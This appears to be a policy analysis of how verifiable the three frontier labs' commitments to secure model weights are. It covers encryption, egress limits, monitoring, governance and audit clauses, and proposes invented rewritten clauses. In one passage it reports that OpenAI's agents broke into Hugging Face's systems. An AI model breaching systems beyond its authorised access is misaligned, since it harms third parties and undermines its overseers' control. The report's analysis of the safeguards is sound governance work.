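Encryption scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key. A thief who takes an encrypted disk but not the key can't use the weights on it.

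OpenAI's wording is the most definite. Its governance framework describes weights as encrypted "at rest and in transit", meaning in storage and while moving across a network. An inspector with inside access could check this by searching storage systems for files as large as a model's weights and trying to load them without a key, and by recording traffic between machines to see whether it is readable. A single unencrypted copy would make the description false, but finding every copy, including old checkpoints and backups, would be hard.

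Anthropic's policy and its May 2025 report both name encryption but do not specify what it covers. If Anthropic encrypted its laptops but not the weights, one inspector might accept that as compliance and another might not.

Even complete encryption at rest and in transit leaves a large gap, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights before the chips can use them. An intruder who controls a running server may be able to copy them from its memory. The inspector should also ask who can obtain the keys, because encryption does little against engineers who can get both the encrypted file and the key.

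Confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data while a chip is working on it, would narrow the gap. In February 2026, Anthropic said one candidate for its "moonshot" security projects was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development. The study was not one of the two projects Anthropic launched in April.

### Software on devices and changes to code

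Thieves often start with an employee's laptop. One defence is an allowlist, a list of the only programs a device may run. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to enforce allowlists on "every endpoint", meaning every laptop, phone or similar device. In May 2025, it reported that it had "implemented binary allowlisting mechanisms" and that these mechanisms, together with its detection software, blocked "less sophisticated malware".

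An inspector could put a harmless unapproved program on a sample of laptops and try to run it. The company's inventory would show whether any devices lacked the control. The October plan is easier to check than the later description because one unprotected laptop would contradict the word "every", but the plan was non-binding. The later description would be true even if the control covered only some devices. Allowlists also do not stop a thief who misuses an approved program, such as the tool that engineers use to copy files.

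Attackers can also get in through outdated software. Anthropic planned to restrict access for devices that fall behind on critical updates, which an inspector could test by leaving one laptop without an update. OpenAI requires "consistent patching" of known flaws but sets no deadline, so inspectors could disagree about whether a company that took 40 days to fix a serious flaw had been consistent. A limit of, say, 14 days for critical flaws would make the clause checkable and give attackers little help.

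Companies also have to control changes to their own code, since a malicious change could send the weights out. The May 2025 Anthropic report describes three protections for code repositories that contain weights or security systems: additional reviews on "some changes", mandatory cryptographic signatures that show who submitted each change, and teams responsible for the critical parts. Someone with inside access could check the signature rule by using a program to search the whole history for unsigned changes. The review rule can't be checked as worded, because Anthropic does not specify which changes need an additional review.

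OpenAI's broader rule requires a formal process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving all modifications before they go live. OpenAI adds that changes to critical infrastructure "should undergo multi-person approval and review". An inspector could list the changes that reached critical systems and look for any with only one approver. But "should" is weaker than the "must" in OpenAI's login rule, and OpenAI does not define "critical infrastructure". The clause would be as easy to check as the login rule if OpenAI used "must" and listed its critical systems.

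Automated review makes it harder to count approvals. Anthropic reported that it was using its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. OpenAI's clause says "multi-person", which on a plain reading means people, so one approval from a human and one from a model would not satisfy it. Anthropic's "additional reviews" could include reviews by humans or models.

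Google DeepMind's nearest example is a requirement to process untrusted inputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop a harmful file from affecting other systems. An inspector could test this by feeding in a file that tries to reach the wider network. Someone with inside access could check the requirement if Google DeepMind promised it and defined "untrusted".

### Monitoring

Monitoring is meant to reveal an intruder in time for staff to respond. OpenAI requires "24x7 on-call staff" to detect and respond to security incidents, and Google DeepMind's examples for level 2+ include "24/7 incident response capabilities". (The governance framework promises "27/7/365", evidently a misprint.)

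OpenAI's clause names one of the clearest controls in any of the companies' commitments. An inspector with inside access could check the staffing by looking for uncovered hours in a year of staff rotas, then setting off a test alarm at three in the morning on a public holiday and timing the response. But the clause also requires staff to respond "rapidly", and inspectors could disagree about whether a 40-minute response met that.

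Staff can respond only to what the systems record. In its policy, Anthropic expected to use log management and asset monitoring, and its May 2025 report describes central logs with automated alerts for suspicious activity. OpenAI requires itself to log and review access. An inspector could test these controls by opening a weight file at a known time and checking whether the event reached the central log and whether anybody noticed. Each test covers one path to the weights, so the inspector would have to repeat it for the backup copies and for each cloud provider.

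Anthropic also uses honeypots, decoys that produce few false alarms because no honest employee has a reason to touch them. In October 2024 it planned to include fake model weights among them. An inspector with inside access who knows where a honeypot is can confirm that it exists by opening it and waiting for the alert. Honeypot locations have to stay secret, so a private inspection suits them better than a detailed public promise.

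Google DeepMind also suggests two active measures: "proactive threat hunting", in which staff search for intruders who have not set off an alarm, and tests by people imitating well-resourced attackers. Records would show that both took place but not how thorough the searches were, and a company could satisfy the wording by searching for one afternoon a year.

### Limits on outbound data

Anthropic reported that it limits how fast data can leave the secure computing environments that hold its model weights. Something as small as a stolen password could still leave almost instantly, but a file of a terabyte or more would take time, and staff may notice the traffic and block it before the transfer finishes.

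An inspector could confirm that a limit exists by sending out a large harmless file and measuring its speed. To judge whether the limit helps, the inspector also needs the figure. The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

- At 10 megabits a second, copying it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days.
- At 1 gigabit a second, copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or a little over 2 hours.

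Anthropic's description would be true of either limit. At the lower speed, staff would have more than a week to notice the leak, while at the higher one, a thief could finish overnight. Since Anthropic gave no figure, an inspector who checked only for a cap could confirm that it existed, but not that it was sufficient.

The limit has to be low enough for the company's staff to respond in time. If they need three days to spot and stop a slow leak, the limit for a one-terabyte model must be below about 31 megabits a second. If the thief can first compress the weights to half their size, it must be below about 15 megabits a second.

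The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each machine or to all of them together. A cap of 10 megabits a second on each of 100 machines allows 1 gigabit a second in total, so a thief who controls all of them could again copy the weights out in about two hours. A company can't set the cap as low as it likes, because its answers to customers also have to go out. A service that sends a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, needs 32 megabits a second for the text alone. That is above the safe limit in the three-day example, so the company would have to route and check this traffic separately.

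In May 2025, Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and the approach experimental. It did not claim that the limits were low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, but expected them to become low enough "over time". The control may already have been useful in other ways, as Anthropic reported that building it had forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems.

A company worried about revealing its exact limit could publish a minimum time instead, such as "copying a full set of weights through our monitored connections would take at least 30 days". Outsiders could compare that with a stated response time without learning the model's size or the speed of any connection. They would still need an inspector to confirm the figure and look for connections the limit doesn't cover.

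OpenAI's governance framework describes "restricted egress by default" (limits on outbound traffic) for the sandboxes in which its models run, and "rate limited" access to model parameters. An inspector could check the default egress setting, but "by default" allows exceptions, and OpenAI gives no figure for the rate limit. Google DeepMind names measures to "prevent data exfiltration" (data theft) only at level 3, and does not describe them.

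A network with no outside connection would be a stricter control than a speed limit. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on such a network. In May 2026, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it used its prototype environments mainly to measure how much isolation reduced productivity. In October it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". An inspector can test isolation by trying to send data out, which is simpler than judging a speed limit. Anthropic has so far announced a plan with no date, so it cannot have broken it yet.

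### Supply chain

A company's systems depend on hardware and software from hundreds of suppliers, and an attacker can get in by tampering with one of those products before the company installs it.

In its policy, Anthropic expected to keep an inventory of software, check the integrity of components, and control hardware purchases. Its May 2025 report describes buying from "a restricted list of vetted vendors", scanning outside software for known flaws, and verifying signatures when the company builds its own software. For the last of these, Anthropic follows SLSA, a public framework for recording how software was made.

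An inspector could compare purchase records with the vendor list, then choose a program running on an important server and trace it back through its signed records to the original code. The inspector could also try to install an unsigned program to test whether the system blocks it. With inside access, all of these descriptions can be checked except the SLSA level, because SLSA has several levels of strictness and Anthropic's report does not specify which one it meets.

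OpenAI requires "sourcing hardware and software from reputable sources" and continuous vetting of suppliers. The vetting should leave records, but "reputable" sets no standard. One inspector might call parts from an unknown reseller a breach, while another might accept them because the reseller has good reviews. OpenAI could fix this by promising to buy only from an approved list, as Anthropic describes. It wouldn't need to publish the list.

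Google DeepMind gives the example of reviewing training data for signs of tampering, which guards against someone corrupting a model and has little to do with theft. An Anthropic project to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights has the same limit. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had begun signing "all of our internal token traffic" for that purpose, and that this had already caught one rare, harmless fault. An inspector could test the claim by looking for unsigned traffic, since any would contradict "all". But a thief who only copied the weights would leave the outputs unchanged, so verifying them would not reveal the theft.

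### Staffing

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required "sufficient resources in security", which Anthropic expected to mean "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". In its May 2025 report, Anthropic gave the share as 5.2 percent and described this as "fulfilling this commitment", so it treated the figure as a commitment even though the policy had introduced it with "we expect". This is some evidence that Anthropic also saw the other "we expect" lists as more than forecasts, though it did not say so.

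The number looks easy to check until someone has to decide which jobs are "security-adjacent". Suppose an invented firm has 2,000 employees, so it needs between 100 and 200 people in this work:

| Whom the firm counts | People added | Total | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security team | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Also guards and compliance staff | 30 | 90 | 4.5% |
| Also IT staff who manage laptops and accounts | 40 | 130 | 6.5% |
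| Also engineers who maintain login and cloud systems | 90 | 220 | 11% |

The firm falls short on the first two counts, meets the expectation on the third and exceeds it on the fourth, although its staff and their jobs are the same in all four. The result also depends on how an inspector reads "dedicated". If the 90 engineers spend a third of their time on security, they amount to 30 full-time workers, which brings the total to 160, or 8 percent. An inspector who thinks part-time work is not "dedicated" would leave them out and get 6.5 percent.

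Anthropic's result is especially sensitive to these choices because it is so close to the threshold. In the invented firm, 5.2 percent would be 104 people, and reclassifying five of them would bring the share just below 5 percent, though that would probably still count as "roughly" 5 percent. The share also depends on hiring elsewhere. If the firm kept its 130 security workers and hired 1,000 salespeople, the share would fall from 6.5 to 4.3 percent without any change to the protection of the weights.

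As worded, the staffing clause can be checked only when a company is far outside the range by every reasonable way of counting staff. A list of the job titles that count and a rule for part-time work would make it checkable. An inspector could then check the figure from personnel records, which are much less sensitive than the records of a security system.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI give no staffing numbers. Google DeepMind's examples include "dedicated insider risk teams" and background checks for people with sensitive access. The background checks would make a good control clause if Google DeepMind promised them, because an inspector could take the list of everyone who can reach the weights and look for a completed check dated before each person's access began. A promise to have a team would be harder to check, since it's unclear whether two people would be enough to count as a team.

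OpenAI's governance framework describes employees and contractors as "screened and subject to regular training". Naming contractors makes clear that the rule covers them, which is often in doubt. An inspector could confirm from personnel files that some screening took place, but OpenAI does not specify what screening involves, so a phone call to a former employer might be enough.

### Physical security and other companies' data centres

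Physical controls stop thieves from walking out with a disk or attaching a device to a server. Anthropic's May 2025 report describes layered office security, guest procedures, and secure destruction of storage media. In October 2024, Anthropic had also planned staged break-ins to test its defences and regular searches for hidden surveillance devices.

An inspector can check the destruction of media by using serial numbers to compare the drives the company bought with those still in use and those it recorded as destroyed. Any drive missing from both lists needs an explanation. To check door controls, the inspector can compare entry logs with the list of authorised people, or send a tester with a false badge. Both checks are possible with inside access, though Anthropic would first have to define who may enter which areas.

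Much of this concerns offices, but Anthropic's models also run in other companies' data centres. OpenAI's governance framework describes "access controls and inspections" for the infrastructure that hosts its weights, but does not specify how often anyone inspects it. Google DeepMind reserves "enhanced data center security" for level 4. Anthropic's October 2026 goal for its own data centres does not specify the measures.

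The fourth criterion of the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above" when they run on other companies' premises. An inspector with inside access could check this process clause by comparing the list of places where the models run with the documents for each. However, the clause requires a document, which does not by itself secure the premises.

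Anthropic's report goes further and describes partners as having to implement "equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, protections against insiders, and approval before anyone deploys a model. An inspector could check the named controls, but would need the partner's records as well as Anthropic's, and could get them only if the contract between the two companies allowed it. It is harder to check whether a partner's controls are "equivalent". Competent inspectors could disagree, for example, about a cloud provider that has no cap on outbound data but guards its buildings much better than Anthropic guards its offices.

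## Clauses that rest on a judgment of adequacy, and clauses that allow less

A company can have every control on its list working and its model weights can still be easy to steal, so someone has to judge whether the protection is adequate. In each framework, that judgment depends on a short phrase. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required it to be "highly protected", Google DeepMind describes its levels as "generally aligned" with RAND's, and OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk. All three companies have also given themselves ways to apply less protection than they describe.

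### "Highly protected against most attackers"

Anthropic did the most to explain its phrase, "highly protected". Version 2.2 of its policy listed the attackers it meant and set four criteria: threat modelling, security controls, plans for audits, and documents on how models would meet the standard on partners' premises. Anthropic wrote only that it would "need to satisfy" these criteria, which makes them necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The criteria also rest on judgments of adequacy, since they required "strong" perimeters, "effective" monitoring and sufficient resources.

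Anthropic attached no success rate to "highly", so one inspector could reasonably take it to mean stopping 90 percent of attempts and another 99 percent. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft would be 88 percent under the first reading and 18 percent under the second.

"Most" causes a different problem, because in "most attackers' attempts" it could describe the attackers or the attempts. If 950 groups of unskilled hacktivists and 50 skilled criminal groups wanted the weights, a system that stopped all the hacktivists and none of the criminals would protect against 95 percent of attackers. Counting attackers this way is a poor reading, since Anthropic put organised crime in scope, but the wording allows it. Anthropic could have ruled it out by promising to stop most attempts by each kind of attacker on its list.

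Anthropic's current policy doesn't use the phrase. Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that theft of the weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic thus comes close to admitting that two competent people could disagree about whether the same argument was strong enough.

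### "Generally aligned" with RAND's levels

Google DeepMind defines "Security level N" in a footnote as controls and detection "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL N". It adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, and justifies this by quoting RAND's caution about the lists.

That caution is a good reason not to treat a completed list as proof of security, but a weaker reason to leave the list out. Without the list, an inspector has to judge what RAND's goal requires and then how closely Google must meet it. The goal for SL3 is a system that can "likely" thwart crime syndicates or insiders. Suppose Google's controls would stop 60 percent of such attempts. One inspector might call that likely. Another might think the goal requires 80 percent but accept 60 as "generally aligned" with it, and a third might decide that 60 percent is too low on either reading.

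Google DeepMind could use RAND's lists without treating them as a standard. For each listed measure, it could record whether it has adopted the measure and, if not, what it uses for the same purpose. An inspector could check that the record was complete and accurate, but not whether every substitute was as good as the listed measure.

One sentence in the framework ties these "recommended" levels to Google DeepMind's own conduct. Under the framework's rules on acceptable risk, a model past a critical threshold "will be deemed" acceptable for further development or deployment if it meets two conditions, one on safeguards in use and one on the security of the weights. Protection at the recommended level can satisfy the security condition. It makes sense to apply this condition to further development as well as deployment, because the risk begins as soon as the weights exist.

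The sentence is still weaker than a promise to stop, because Google DeepMind writes that it will accept the risk "if" the conditions hold, not "only if" they do. Most readers would take "if" to mean "only if", but Google DeepMind knew how to word a firm restriction, since it writes elsewhere that external releases take place "only after" a review. The security condition also contains an "or" that allows Google DeepMind to accept less than the recommended level.

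### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not define "sufficiently minimize". Minimizing a risk usually means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" changes this to making it small enough.

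The decision depends on the model's capability, the risks in OpenAI's threat model, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI gives no threshold for any of these. Suppose safeguards reduce the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. One inspector might accept the tenfold reduction, while another might object that it still leaves an average of five deaths a year.

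It is also unclear how far the phrase covers stolen weights. For models at the High threshold, OpenAI pairs the phrase with a separate requirement for "appropriate security controls" during development. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI counts security controls as "safeguards", so the phrase seems to cover theft there.

"Appropriate" is no easier to check. In its governance framework, OpenAI writes that it implements "appropriate security mitigations". When it announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI reported more testing of its safeguards and security controls so that they would be "appropriate" for deploying such a model. An inspector could start with OpenAI's list of security practices, but even after finding every practice in place, they could not tell from the wording whether the result was appropriate for Astra.

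### Who decides, and who can overrule them

In all three companies, the people who judge whether protection is adequate work for the company that has to pay for it.

| Text | Who judges the security of the weights | Who else takes part | Stated power to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before the company goes ahead | None |
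| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same two people | Board and Trust see the decision promptly afterwards | Board and Trust must approve if a comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "We" | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | None |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group recommends; a board committee can ask for reports | Board can reverse the decision |

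Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. Under version 2.2, the officer also made "judgment calls" on what the policy meant. Under a footnote, where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the officer's or the chief executive's judgment and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. The two of them could therefore decide what "highly protected" meant and whether Anthropic met that standard. An inspector applying the policy's own rule would have had to accept their reading, even if it was generous. Version 3.4 drops the footnote but leaves interpretation to the officer.

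Version 2.2 gave the board no vote on whether the safeguards were good enough, though the board could presumably have replaced the chief executive. Anthropic also didn't have to hear from outsiders before deciding. It promised to seek outside feedback in general, partly to improve its methods later, but for high-stakes issues it said only that the two executives would "likely" ask for feedback beforehand.

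Version 3.4 adds a stronger check. The board and the Trust must both approve a report if the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk rivals already create plays a "major role" in it. An inspector could look for the two approvals in the minutes, but would find it harder to establish whether the argument had played a major role, because executives who wanted to avoid a vote could base their case on something else and mention the rivals only briefly.

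Google DeepMind gives the least detail. It says an "appropriate governance function" reviews releases, but doesn't name that body or explain who sits on it. For the security of the weights, it says only "we assess", without specifying who does the assessing. An inspector who found a signed approval might therefore be unable to tell whether the right person had signed it. For a model past a critical threshold, Google DeepMind requires a written safety case when it reviews deployment safeguards, but it doesn't clearly require one for safeguards against theft. The security assessment methods it mentions are penetration testing (staged attacks on its own systems) and "other kinds of assessments".

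OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards as well as thresholds. OpenAI says its leaders are asked whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". They can decide without the group's participation. They also choose the group's chair, who has the final word within it, and appoint its members for only one year at a time, so members who often recommended delay might not expect another term.

The OpenAI board's ability to reverse a decision is the clearest power to overrule in the three current frameworks, because it does not depend on what kind of argument the executives used. It works better for releases than for weight security. The board can withdraw a model released too early, but by the time it learns that the we‌ight protections were too weak, somebody may already have the weights.

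### When a rival's weak security lowers the bar

Google DeepMind can skip the recommended level if it otherwise assesses "that the level of security applied is adequate". The two examples it gives are protections that match or exceed those on other models with similar capabilities or risks, and a judgment that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

The argument for the comparison is that guarding one copy of a dangerous ability does little good if a thief can get the same ability elsewhere. This is convincing when another developer has published the weights of an equally capable model, but much less so when the rival's weights are only badly guarded. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 19 percent.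 If one company alone reduces its risk to 1 percent, that chance falls to about 11 percent. The benefit would be smaller if thieves who gave up on the first company turned to the second, but it would disappear only if they were sure to succeed there.

Google DeepMind would also need to know how well its rivals protect their weights. Published frameworks don't provide this information, because they mostly describe what a company recommends or plans. Companies could share it through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, but each has a reason not to tell competitors where its defences are weak. Google runs some of Anthropic's models in its own data centres, so it knows part of one rival's arrangements. That wouldn't show it how Anthropic controls its own staff, and the contract might forbid using what it did learn. Everyone can observe the level of protection only when weights are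 openly published, because those weights have no protection. For a closed rival, an inspector would need access to both companies to confirm that their security levels matched.

Even with that access, the inspector would have to choose which models to compare. If four similar models had protection at SL1, SL2, SL3 and SL3, Google DeepMind could match the weakest with SL1 but would need SL3 to match the strongest. The clause also refers only to "other models", whereas Google DeepMind's comparisons of deployment safeguards specify publicly available models and, in one passage, "non-Google" ones. Google DeepMind could therefore arguably find a new model's protection adequate because it equals the protection on its own previous model. The inspector could easily check that comparison, but it would not show that either model was secure.

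OpenAI also has an exception for weaker rivals, with more conditions. OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
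- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made an announcement, though they could not detect an adjustment that it kept quiet about. An inspector with inside access could compare the requirements before and after. The condition on relative protection may require very little, because if the rival has published its weights, any security at all is more protective.

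OpenAI may not need the exception. In its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, the Safety Advisory Group considers four factors, one of which is the risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of their safeguards. If a rival's safeguards were weak, the group could therefore judge OpenAI's existing safeguards sufficient without a formal adjustment, and OpenAI would have nothing to acknowledge. Competent inspectors could disagree about whether OpenAI had used the exception or the ordinary process. OpenAI could prevent this by stating that any reliance on a rival's weaker safeguards counts as an adjustment.

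Anthropic's version 2.2 had a looser exception than OpenAI's, also in a footnote. If a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was "on track" to do so, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic could act on a forecast, and did not have to confirm anything about the rival or stay ahead of it.

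### Commitments that grow when rivals do more

In Appendix A of its current policy, Anthropic reverses the direction of these clauses by committing to do more when it has a clear lead or when its rivals are careful. The appendix's two promises to delay development apply only to models past the automated research threshold. Anthropic has reportedly said that it met this threshold, so whether the promises now apply seems to depend on the evidence about its rivals.

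Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on evidence that will be hard to get. The company needs strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there were five such competitors, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of providing that evidence, all five would do so only about 17 percent of the time. One secretive company would keep the promise from taking effect. Even if it did take effect, Anthropic would have to match the others' overall reduction of risk only "as far as we can tell".

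A third commitment covers individual protections. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay development to do so. If a rival moved its weights to an isolated network, Anthropic could reply that isolation would cost it more because its researchers work differently. An inspector could examine the budget but might not be able to tell whether the costs were comparable or the effort significant.

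### Anthropic's interim measures

Version 2.2 also covered the period between discovering that a model needed ASL-3 protection and having that protection ready. In that case Anthropic had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The policy set out three steps:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3 but were faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's example was to keep the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network.
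- If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would delete the weights.
- In the meantime, it would not train a model with comparable or greater capabilities. If a model in training reached that point, it would pause until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place.

On paper, the temporary measures had to be as good as the permanent ones, so Anthropic would have gained time and convenience without lowering the standard. But much of the wording rested on judgment. "Promptly" set no deadline, and the two executives decided whether the temporary measures gave equal assurance.

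The deletion clause was stricter than anything in the current frameworks. An inspector could show that a deletion was incomplete by finding a remaining copy. But the duty to delete applied only if the executives concluded that no interim measure was adequate, which Anthropic expected to be rare. A company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to find an interim measure adequate. The ban on further training was the easiest part to check, because Anthropic defined comparable capability using its measure of effective computing power, and an inspector could tell from training logs when a run passed the limit.

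### Flexible wording against fixed lists

The companies have serious reasons for relying on judgment. Attackers change their methods, so a list of controls that is sufficient one year may not be the next. Google DeepMind expects the measures behind each level to "evolve substantially". Anthropic found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and OpenAI warns against reading its examples as a definitive checklist. RAND is similarly cautious about its own benchmarks. Withholding some details also helps protect the defences.

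OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 partly supports this argument. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and Astra showed signs of Critical capability, OpenAI decided that its research environments needed stronger security. It required stricter isolation for jobs that run code written by models, and separated risky jobs from the internet so that one compromised service would not give them access to it. A company that cared only about complying with a list from 2025 could have completed the list without making these changes.

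But OpenAI used its judgment to write new requirements, and some of them were precise. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules concern the behaviour of models more than theft by people, but they show that a company can publish exact figures in a fast-moving field. Changing threats are therefore a reason to let companies revise their lists quickly, but not much of a reason to have no list. A new kind of attack may make two-person approval insufficient, but it rarely makes it useless, so a company can keep that control while adding others.

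Box-ticking can also happen under flexible wording, because staff can still concentrate on the measures they expect others to look at. Anthropic had already replaced its detailed list with broader requirements when it put what Karnofsky considers too much effort into limits on outgoing data. A fixed list may make the problem worse.

The main objection to relying on judgment is that the company judges whether it has met its own commitment. It pays for security and for any delay, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so its decision-makers may sincerely come to believe that the existing protection is adequate. Outsiders cannot tell a careful judgment from a convenient one, because the company would announce both in the same words. Employees who think the protection is too weak also have little basis for a complaint, since their chief executive can disagree with them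 without breaking any rule.

The companies' cautious decisions on Claude Opus 4 and Astra show that they don't always choose the convenient answer, but those decisions were about how dangerous a model was, not whether its weights were safe. OpenAI's pauses in August are better evidence that a company will judge its own security inadequate, because OpenAI did so and accepted an expensive delay. But OpenAI had just had an incident that affected another company, and a company without one might be slower to doubt its own security.

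It is better to use both kinds of wording, for different purposes. A company needs judgment to decide what it should do beyond its existing list. But judgment is a poor test of whether the company kept its promise, and a dated list that it may add to at any time works better.

### Three clauses rewritten

The rewrites below are invented. Each keeps roughly the company's aim but changes what an inspector has to establish.

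Anthropic's "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" could become a test:

> Twice a year, an outside team approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust will have three months and at least $1 million to copy a decoy file from the systems that hold our weights. If the team succeeds, we will pause the training of more capable models until the team can no longer use the route it took.

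The budget matches the top of the range for OC3, RAND's class of attackers that includes crime syndicates. Inspectors could disagree about how skilled the team was, but they could hardly disagree about whether the file got out. Anthropic could add the clause to its current policy to give "ASL-3 protections" a more definite meaning.

The fees would be at least $2 million a year, which is small beside the cost of training a leading model, but staff would also lose time, and a single lucky break-in could halt training for weeks. The team would learn a lot about Anthropic's defences, so its report would itself be worth stealing. Passing would also be weak evidence of security. The team could not bribe or threaten employees as a real criminal group might, and even a team with a one-in-three chance of breaking in on each test would fail on both tests in a year about 44 percent of the time.

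For Google DeepMind, the clause to change is the one under which it may "otherwise assess" its security as adequate:

> Before we further develop or deploy a model that has passed a critical capability threshold, we will put in place every control on our dated list for the recommended level. We may omit a control only if another developer has published the weights of a model that scores at least as high on our tests for that capability. We will announce each omission within 14 days and name the other model.

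An inspector with inside access could compare the list with the systems and check the test scores. Nobody would have to guess how well a closed rival guards its weights. Thieves would learn from the announcement that a model had weaker protection, but they would have little reason to steal it if they could download an equivalent model.

Google DeepMind would give up a good deal of freedom. It would have to revise the list before replacing a listed control with an equally good one, and one missing control could hold up a model. It would also have to pay for protection that careless rivals go without, a burden its present wording is meant to limit. If it relied on test scores, and the published model scored well but was less useful to an attacker than its own, it would be relaxing protection of the more dangerous model.

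OpenAI might seem able to fix "sufficiently minimize" with a number, such as a yearly chance of theft below 1 in 1,000. That would only look precise. Nobody can observe such a probability, and two competent experts could easily give estimates that differ tenfold. Changing who has to agree would be more useful:

> For each model at the High threshold, the Safety Advisory Group will record every week whether each required security practice is in place. If one is missing for more than 72 hours, work on the model will stop unless the board votes to let it continue. We will publish the number of such votes every quarter.

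An inspector could compare the group's records with OpenAI's systems, and the published count with the board's minutes. OpenAI would first have to decide which practices are mandatory and set numerical requirements for vague ones such as "consistent patching". Attackers could learn from the quarterly count that a gap had existed, but not where.

The main drawback would be slower decisions. OpenAI's leaders can currently act without waiting for the advisory group, which could matter in an emergency. Under the rewrite, they might need several directors to vote over a weekend on a fault that engineers expected to fix on Monday. Directors who faced many such votes might start approving requests without much thought, although the published count would show how often they approved them. OpenAI could also no longer judge its defences as a whole. It builds security in layers so that one can fail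 while the others hold, so the rewritten clause would sometimes stop work on a model whose weights were still well protected.

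## What evidence each company promises and what it has published

Outsiders can't inspect the systems that hold a company's weights, so they depend on what the company lets others examine and what it publishes. OpenAI makes the broadest promise about security audits, and Anthropic has the most detailed rules for publishing reports and having them reviewed. In its framework, Google DeepMind doesn't promise the public any evidence about weight security.

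| Clause | What someone examines | Who examines it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, audits | The security programme, under plans Anthropic must develop | Partly independent testers, Anthropic expects | Management |
| Anthropic 2.2 and 3.4, compliance review | The policy's main procedural commitments | A third party, about once a year | Not stated |
| Anthropic 3.4, Risk Reports | Risks and protections across its models | Anthropic | The public, with redactions |
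| Anthropic 3.4, external review | The text of a Risk Report | Outside reviewers, under some conditions | Usually the public |
| OpenAI 2, audits | Security controls | Third-party auditors, "regularly" | Internal stakeholders, with a public summary |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, testing | Google's security infrastructure | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, yearly assessment | Adherence to the framework | Not stated | Corporate governance bodies |

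### Plans, audits and summaries

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to "develop plans" to audit its security programme and to share the findings with management. It expected the plans to include checking whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and broad tests by well-known experts at breaking into systems. An inspector could confirm that the plans existed, but a company could argue that it had kept the clause without carrying out any of them, and management could have kept a damning audit to itself.

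The same version described the yearly third-party review as something nobody had yet done for a policy of this kind. Version 3.4 keeps the review, and in both versions Anthropic limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore establish whether the company published its reports on time and sent them to the right people, but would not say whether a criminal group could steal the weights. Anthropic also doesn't promise to publish the review, so if none appears on its website, outsiders can't tell whether the company skipped it or kept it private.

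OpenAI promises more in writing. It says it "will require" several practices for models at the High threshold, including regular validation of its security controls by third-party auditors. The auditors are supposed to check compliance with relevant standards and "robustness against identified threats", which a compliance audit may not test. OpenAI also lists periodic sharing of findings, remediation efforts and key metrics with internal stakeholders, and a public summary of them.

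OpenAI has said that its public summary should include findings, repairs and metrics, so anyone can look for one and check its contents. A page listing OpenAI's security certificates would not be enough, because certificates contain none of these. However, OpenAI promises summaries only "periodically", with no deadline, so it can always say that the next one is still to come. The clause, like everything in OpenAI's "Illustrative" appendix, may also be optional.

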